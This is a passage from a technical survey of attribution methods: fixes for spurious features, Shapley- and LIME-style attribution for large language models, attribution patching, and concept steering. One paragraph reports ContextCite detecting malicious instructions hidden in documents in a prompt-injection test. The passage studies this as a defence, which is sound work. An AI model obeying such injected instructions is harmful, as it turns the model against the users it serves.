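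The evidence that scores work as a training signal is stronger, especially for R4 and for the combined method. In nearly all of these experiments, however, the scores helped to remove a fault that the researchers already knew about, and the marks came from people or from simple rules about colour and position. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats success in such training as evidence for an attribution method, but not as a replacement for tests of faithfulness. The experiment with top-layer attention shows why, since a score can respond to a penalty while the rest of the network changes little.

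The idea that scores show which change will succeed has the least support. For example, the pneumonia model rated asthma patients as low-risk. A high score for asthma would reveal the problem, and a penalty could make the model ignore asthma. But asthma patients are at greater risk, so the model would still underestimate the danger to them. Fixing the model requires knowing how hospitals treated these patients, and the scores do not contain that information.

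Ghitu and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues showing that when a dataset has several spurious features, reducing a model's reliance on one can increase its reliance on the others. A developer therefore has to test the corrected model on data where the spurious pattern does not hold.

### Fixes that need no scores

Someone who knows about a spurious feature can often change the data directly. Leaving out the skin images with patches worked almost as well as CDEP, and shuffling pixels improved predictions on the X-rays. But when the pneumonia data had no spurious pattern, shuffling lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.50.

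Another option is to reweight the data. G-DRO concentrates training on the group of examples the network currently handles worst. It needs a group label for each example, such as "benign with patch", but no marks on the image. In Heo and colleagues' tests on skin lesions, G-DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 55.9% to 58.5%. The gradient penalty reached 60.2% and a combined method reached 67.5%. G-DRO also lowered average accuracy from 77.3% to 66.6%, while the combined method raised it to 79.6%. Heo and colleagues note that the comparison is unfair to G-DRO, because the other methods had more detailed information about each image.

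Collecting more varied data is the most direct solution, but it can be impractical in medicine, and more data from the same hospitals may contain the same pattern. Reweighting only works if some training examples break the pattern. Every training digit had a grey square whose shade matched its label, so there were no examples to reweight, and removing the images with squares would have left nothing to train on. In such a case, marking the irrelevant area gives the network information that the labels alone cannot provide.

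## Attribution in large language models

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one partly at random. Attribution is harder for these models than for a credit model with a few dozen columns, because the input can run to thousands of tokens, their meaning depends on how they combine, a second run can give a different answer, and the answer may be several pages long. Researchers have adapted LIME and Shapley values to these conditions, and have also started to attribute outputs to parts of the network instead of parts of the input.

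### What counts as the prediction

Attribution scores divide up a number, so the user must first choose a number to stand for the model's answer. If the answer is a single word, such as "true" or "false", the model's probability for that word will do. For longer answers, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use the probability that the model would write exactly the same response R, given the context C and the query Q:

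p(R | C, Q) = p(r₁ | C, Q) · p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) · …

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. This product shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. A response of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a total probability of about 0.00003, so most methods work with logarithms.

With this choice, the model only computes the probability of a fixed text, so the result does not vary from run to run. But the scores explain why the model was likely to give this answer in these exact words. If removing a document changes only the wording of the answer, the probability of the original response can still fall sharply.

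The alternative is to let the model answer again and measure how similar the new answer is to the original. A good similarity measure can recognize paraphrases, but the result is again affected by randomness in the model's answers. With AI agents, which carry out chains of actions, someone also has to decide whether to explain a single action, such as deleting a file, or the outcome of the whole task.

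### Shapley values with random answers

In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) examined which of Shapley's axioms still hold when a model's answers vary. In their experiments, they removed some features from the prompt and asked the model again. They took v(S) to be the similarity between the new answer and the original, measured by a second model that converts texts into vectors.

Completeness holds only if each v(S) has the same value wherever it occurs in the formula. Suppose the sentiment model from the earlier examples were random, and gave 0.9 for "good" alone the first time and 0.8 the second. If the score for "not" uses 0.9 and the score for "good" uses 0.8, the scores are −0.45 and 0, which sum to −0.45 instead of −0.4.

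Naudot and colleagues compared four ways of computing the scores. The sliding-window method in the table computes Shapley values for w neighbouring features while keeping all the others in place, then moves by one feature and averages the results.

| Variant | Model calls for n features | Completeness | Symmetry | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer every time | About n · 2ⁿ | No | Yes | Yes |
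| Stored answers, one per set | 2ⁿ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window | About (n − w + 1) · 2ʷ | No | No | Yes |
| Remove one feature at a time | n + 1 | No | Yes | Yes |

With ten features and a window of three, the sliding window needs about 64 calls instead of 1,024.

The symmetry and dummy properties guarantee less when a model's answers vary. Symmetry guarantees two features equal scores only if swapping one for the other never changes the recorded answer. With varying answers, two features with the same role will usually get slightly different scores, and a useless feature will rarely score exactly zero. Storing the answers restores completeness but hides the variation, and Naudot and colleagues warn that users may think the model is more predictable than it is. Averaging several answers for each set of features reduces the noise but requires more calls to the model.

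Naudot and colleagues tested the variants on GPT-4.1 mini, which suggested diagnoses from lists of 4 to 10 symptoms. The scores from stored answers stayed closest to the standard Shapley values. Removing one symptom at a time gave the least stable results, and a window of three fell in between. These inputs are very short, and the method becomes less practical with reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Naudot and colleagues suggest that those steps could also serve as features.

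### Which sentences led to an answer

ContextCite keeps the number of features manageable by scoring sentences. It is meant for models that answer from documents, such as search results. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish the sentences that caused a statement from those that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, that sentence caused the statement even though no sentence supports it.

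The algorithm has three steps:

1. Delete a random selection of sentences and compute the probability p of the original response. Repeat this with other selections.
2. Convert each probability into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear model better.
3. Fit a linear surrogate with Lasso and use its weights as the scores.

This method is LIME without the kernel, so it weights every selection equally. Apart from the effect of Lasso, its scores therefore estimate Banzhaf values, not Shapley values.

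Lasso suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. For one question about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences and the method used 32 selections. Two sentences accounted for most of the response, and the effect of deleting both was close to the sum of their separate effects.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news articles to summarize. They measured how much the probability of a statement fell when they deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences, and whether the scores predicted the effects of random deletions. With only 32 selections of sentences, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, sentence similarity and removing one sentence at a time. Attention weights did almost as well on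 Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

The scores also had practical uses. Llama-3-8B was better at judging whether its own answers were correct when it saw only the top-ranked sentences instead of the whole context, and its answers improved when it regenerated them from those sentences alone. In a test of prompt injection, where malicious instructions are hidden in the documents, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time. This is a favourable case, because an instruction that takes over the response must have a large effect on it. But attribution is useful here, since a reader who sees the sentence will immediately recognize it as a problem.

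When the method explains one statement in a longer response, it keeps the earlier part of the response fixed. If the model copied a date from a document into its first sentence, it may repeat the date later even after the method removes the document. The document can then get a low score for the later sentence, although the date came from that document.

### Interactions among hundreds of words

ContextCite's surrogate is linear, like LIME's, so it misses interactions. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words treat "never" and "fails" as LIME treated "not" and "bad". Long texts have too many word combinations to check them all, because 1,000 words form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three.

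SPEX writes the model's output as a sum with one coefficient F(T) for every set of features T:

f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| · F(T)

Here |S ∩ T| is the number of features in T that are present. For the review "not good", the coefficients are 0.475 for the empty set, 0.225 for "not", −0.025 for "good" and −0.175 for the pair. With both words present, the output is 0.475 − 0.225 + 0.025 − 0.175 = 0.1. The Shapley values are −2 times the single-word coefficients, or −0.45 for "not" and +0.05 for "good", so they don't depend on the coefficient of the pair, which SPEX keeps.

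This sum is called a Fourier transform. A text of n words has 2ⁿ coefficients, but Kang and colleagues found that nearly all of them are close to zero. SPEX uses this to find the large ones:

1. It hides words in carefully designed patterns, so that the model's outputs reveal sums of many coefficients. Because so few are large, many of these sums contain only one large coefficient.
2. It repeats the measurements with shifted patterns. Each shift either changes the sign of a coefficient or leaves it alone, depending on which words belong to the set, so the signs identify the words. The patterns come from an error-correcting code, which tolerates some wrong signs.
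3. It uses the coefficients it has found to improve the remaining estimates, and repeats the search until nothing changes.

The number of model calls is about C · 2ᵇ · t · log n, where n is the number of words, and the experiments used C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5. Going from 100 words to 1,000 therefore increases the number of calls by only half. But *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that 100 words already take about 20,000 calls.

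ProxySPEX reduces this number by using the fact that when a group of three words has a large coefficient, the pairs within it usually do too. In two tests, removing one word from an important group left another important group more than 80% of the time. Decision trees are good at learning such patterns because they add one feature at a time. ProxySPEX hides random words, fits a set of boosted trees to the model's outputs, and converts the trees into Fourier coefficients. It keeps the largest coefficients and may re-estimate them with a regression. In the tests, about 200 coefficients were enough.

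| Method | What it scores | Input size | Model calls | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llmSHAP | Items in a prompt | 4–10 in the test | 1,024 for 10 items, with stored answers | Closest to standard Shapley values with stored answers |
| ContextCite | Sentences | 98 in one example | 32–256 | Matched or beat all four alternatives with 32 calls |
| SPEX | Words, sentences and their combinations | Up to about 1,000 | About 20,000 for 100 features | Up to 20% better than scores for single features |
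| ProxySPEX | The same | About 60–512 in the tests | About a tenth as many as SPEX | About 15–25% better than Lasso |

SPEX and ProxySPEX measure faithfulness by R² on randomly masked texts. Each mask hides about half the words, almost always leaving between 170 and 230 visible in a 400-word review. R² therefore measures how well the surrogate predicts the model's response to texts that nobody would write. The researchers also tested removing only the most influential features, which keeps the text closer to the original. In that test, removing the features ProxySPEX chose changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen by methods that ignore interactions.

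Another way to avoid unnatural text is to replace phrases instead of hiding words. Chen and Guo (2026) do this in *Shapley in Context* to explain why FinBERT, a language model for financial text, gives a sentiment score of 0.94 to a sentence about "strong earnings for this quarter". Their baseline is a neutral sentence about a "financial statement for this year", which scores −0.04. "Strong" gets a Shapley value of 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and "for this quarter" −0.02. Three phrases require evaluating only eight versions of the sentence.

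Chen and Guo proved that if a phrase never lowers the output relative to its replacement, whatever the surrounding text, it never gets a negative score. They see this as a reason to trust Shapley values in finance. But many words don't meet this condition, including "good", which lowers the output after "not".

### Comparing the scores with a model's own reasons

A language model can also explain its predictions in words. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, compared such explanations with SHAP scores. They gave three language models 21 facts about a loan from LendingClub and asked for the probability that the borrower would repay it. The models were not trained on these data. Gemma-2-9B reached an AUC of 0.67, Llama-3.1-8B 0.65 and Qwen-2.5-7B 0.61, while LightGBM, a tree ensemble trained on the data, reached 0.73.

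The researchers computed SHAP scores for 250 loans, using four random orders of the features and five background cases. This took about 440 model calls per loan, or 110,000 for each language model. They also asked each model whether a feature has a positive, negative or neutral effect on repayment.

AlMarri and colleagues write in their abstract that the models' explanations "often fail" to agree with SHAP. Their detailed comparison covers only two features and contains one clear mismatch. The models' stated effects for the sub-grade, LendingClub's own risk rating, agreed with the SHAP scores. All three models said that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely, but Gemma's SHAP scores were positive at high ratios.

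The mismatch does not prove that Gemma misdescribed its own behaviour. Four random orders give only rough estimates, and the features are correlated. The question also asked about the feature in general rather than a particular loan, so the answer may reflect ordinary financial knowledge instead of how Gemma made a decision. Raising the ratio in the prompt and reading the new probability would be a more direct test.

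Duplicate information also complicates the comparison between models. The sub-grade had a higher average importance than the grade in LightGBM (0.062 against 0.013) but a lower one in Gemma (0.046 against 0.079). A sub-grade such as B3 already includes the grade, B, so this difference may mean little.

### Moving attribution inside the network

Even perfect scores for every word and combination of words would not show how the model reached its answer. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a changed version of the trolley problem, an ethical puzzle about whether to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley heading towards five people. In their version the trolley is heading away from the people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model got the answer wrong 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among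 four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever".

Kang and colleagues suggest that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle. That is plausible, but the scores also fit a model that overlooked the word "away", or one that took it into account and then reasoned badly.

Researchers also apply attribution to a language model's internal components. Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX on attention heads, which move information between tokens. They treated each head in Llama-3.1-8B as a feature and measured performance on exam questions with some heads removed. Interactions between heads in the same layer mattered more in the deeper layers. Because ProxySPEX accounts for interactions, it could remove more heads than Lasso could.

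A common method, activation patching, runs the model on two inputs, such as the original prompt and one with a crucial word changed. It then copies the activity of one component from one run into the other and records how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once with the gradient:

φᵢ ≈ (aᵢ′ − aᵢ) · ∂f/∂aᵢ

Component i has activity aᵢ on the original prompt and aᵢ′ on the changed one. The formula applies gradient times input, with a baseline, to internal activity, and takes only two forward passes and one backward pass.

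Attribution patching scores depend on the choice of the second prompt, just as input scores depend on the baseline. Saturation also remains a problem, because where the output has levelled off, the gradient is zero and so is the estimate. Attention weights often saturate, and AtP*, a refinement that Kramár and colleagues published in 2024, partly corrects for this by recalculating them.

Interactions cause errors too, because the estimated effects of changing single components need not add up to the effect of changing them together.

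Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, trace a path from the input tokens through internal features to the output. The researchers first train a replacement for parts of the network, made of units that are easier to interpret and only occasionally active. For one prompt, they then calculate how much each unit contributes to later units. The contributions add up exactly because the method holds the attention pattern and the normalization fixed.

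The graph therefore leaves the attention pattern unexplained, as do the newer relevance propagation rules. It also describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original network, and it includes error terms for the difference. The researchers check a graph by changing the units it identifies and seeing whether the original model responds as expected.

### Detecting and changing concepts

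If attribution reveals what a model represents, it should help detect a concept in the model's activity and perhaps change the model's behaviour. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested many methods on both tasks, using two Gemma-2 models and 500 concepts for each of four layers. For detection, each method had to pick out the texts that contained a concept. For steering, it had to make the model include the concept in its response to an unrelated request. Another language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, its relevance to the request and its fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any of the three is zero.

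Difference-in-means, one of the simplest methods, subtracts a model's average activations on texts without a concept from its average activations on texts with it. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations steers the model toward the concept. A linear probe is a classifier trained on the activations to detect the concept, and its weights can also be used as a steering vector. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both detection and steering.

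| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.426 | Not tested |
| Gradient times input | 0.246 | Not tested |

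The gradient methods did worse than chance, which is 0.5. They explained a classifier that Wu and colleagues had trained on the model's activity, and the benchmark combined the resulting token scores into one score per text. Gradient times input got 0.246, which is too low to be random. Reversing every ranking would raise its result to 0.754, so the problem may be partly in how the benchmark used the scores. Even then, it would be far behind difference-in-means.

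The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but was nearly useless for steering. Choosing a latent that was better at detecting concepts did not improve steering either. A direction can therefore carry information about a concept without giving much control over the output.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) explains part of this result by separating latents that respond to a concept in the input from those that push the output towards it. The second kind steered the model much better, while the first had little effect even when it seemed relevant.

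Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used the same idea to challenge AxBench. They labelled latents with tags from the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange, kept only the latents that measurably affected the output, and chose a steering strength for each one. Sparse autoencoders then came close to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that scored 0.615 in AxBench. Prompting still performed better, though Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison somewhat unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions.

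Gradients can also help find changes that steer a model's responses. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) uses them to adjust sparse features, steering responses towards six levels of thinking used in education. Its method scored higher than the alternatives on five of the six levels, measured on AxBench's scale. At "understand" it scored 0.950, compared with 0.907 for a similar method without sparse features and 0.752 for adding a fixed vector. At "evaluate" it led by only 1.399 to 1.389.

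The most direct evidence in favour of attribution comes from *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), which compares an attribution score and a coefficient estimated from data with the measured effect of steering. The coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times larger than the effect and had the wrong sign for 21% to 50% of the pairs tested, depending on the setting. The attribution score had the right sign for 753 of 756 pairs in one group at a moderate steering strength, and for 712 at five times that strength. In the other group, it had the right sign for at least 379 of 380 pairs. The main comparison used much smaller steps, which typically changed the probability of an answer by less than 0.1%, so a correct sign does not mean that a direction is useful for control.

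### Competing proposals

SPEX and ProxySPEX try to improve attribution by adding interactions. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, object that ordinary models are never trained to respond sensibly when part of their input is missing. The measured effect of removing text may then reflect how the model handles strange inputs, and more samples would not fix this. The objection is strong against masking half the words in a text, but weaker against ContextCite, because a document with some sentences missing still looks like ordinary text.

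Other researchers prefer to study the model's internal mechanisms. Madsen and colleagues reply that a probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it, and that sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds find different features. The AxBench results for probes support the first point. But researchers can test a proposed mechanism, however they found it, by changing it and running the model. The steering results show that some internal scores pass such tests.

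Madsen and colleagues, who work at the company Guide Labs, propose building interpretability into training. One of them, Julius Adebayo, also led the work on randomization tests for saliency maps. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns to restore hidden tokens, so a missing token is a normal input for it. Before the output layer, the model passes its activity through a module of concepts, and the score of each possible output token y is an exact sum:

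ℓ(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is the part that no concept accounts for. The researchers compiled more than 33,000 concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them. A user can strengthen or weaken a concept without retraining the model.

Madsen and colleagues trained models of different sizes, across a thousandfold range of computation, and found that such constraints made the models slightly less capable, by an amount that did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This is good evidence that the approach works for a model with 8 billion parameters, though the largest models are far bigger.

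The most serious criticism of concept-based models is leakage, which Mahinpei and colleagues described in 2021. A concept labelled "sports", for example, may also carry information about gender, so its contribution would be numerically correct but its label would mislead the reader. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and do not claim to explain the large network that computes the concepts. Their input scores measure the effect of removing one token at a time, which still hides interactions between tokens.

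A fourth option is to test behaviour directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommended for simpler models. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, did this for the sum "3+2=". Before the sum, they put an optional instruction and up to ten worked examples, half of them wrong, and ran all 8,192 combinations on Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. Wrong examples made both models less likely to answer 5, but correct ones did not always help, and helpful and misleading instructions had contradictory effects. A regression on the separate parts of the prompt explained 72% of the variation in one model and 77% in the other. Combinations of parts must account for most of the rest, because the tests covered every prompt and used the models' probabilities instead of randomly sampled answers.

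The main objection to relying on behaviour is that models with identical test results can work very differently inside, as Madsen and colleagues point out, so they may behave differently on untested inputs. Lauziere and colleagues could test every combination only because they fixed the question and the list of possible additions in advance.
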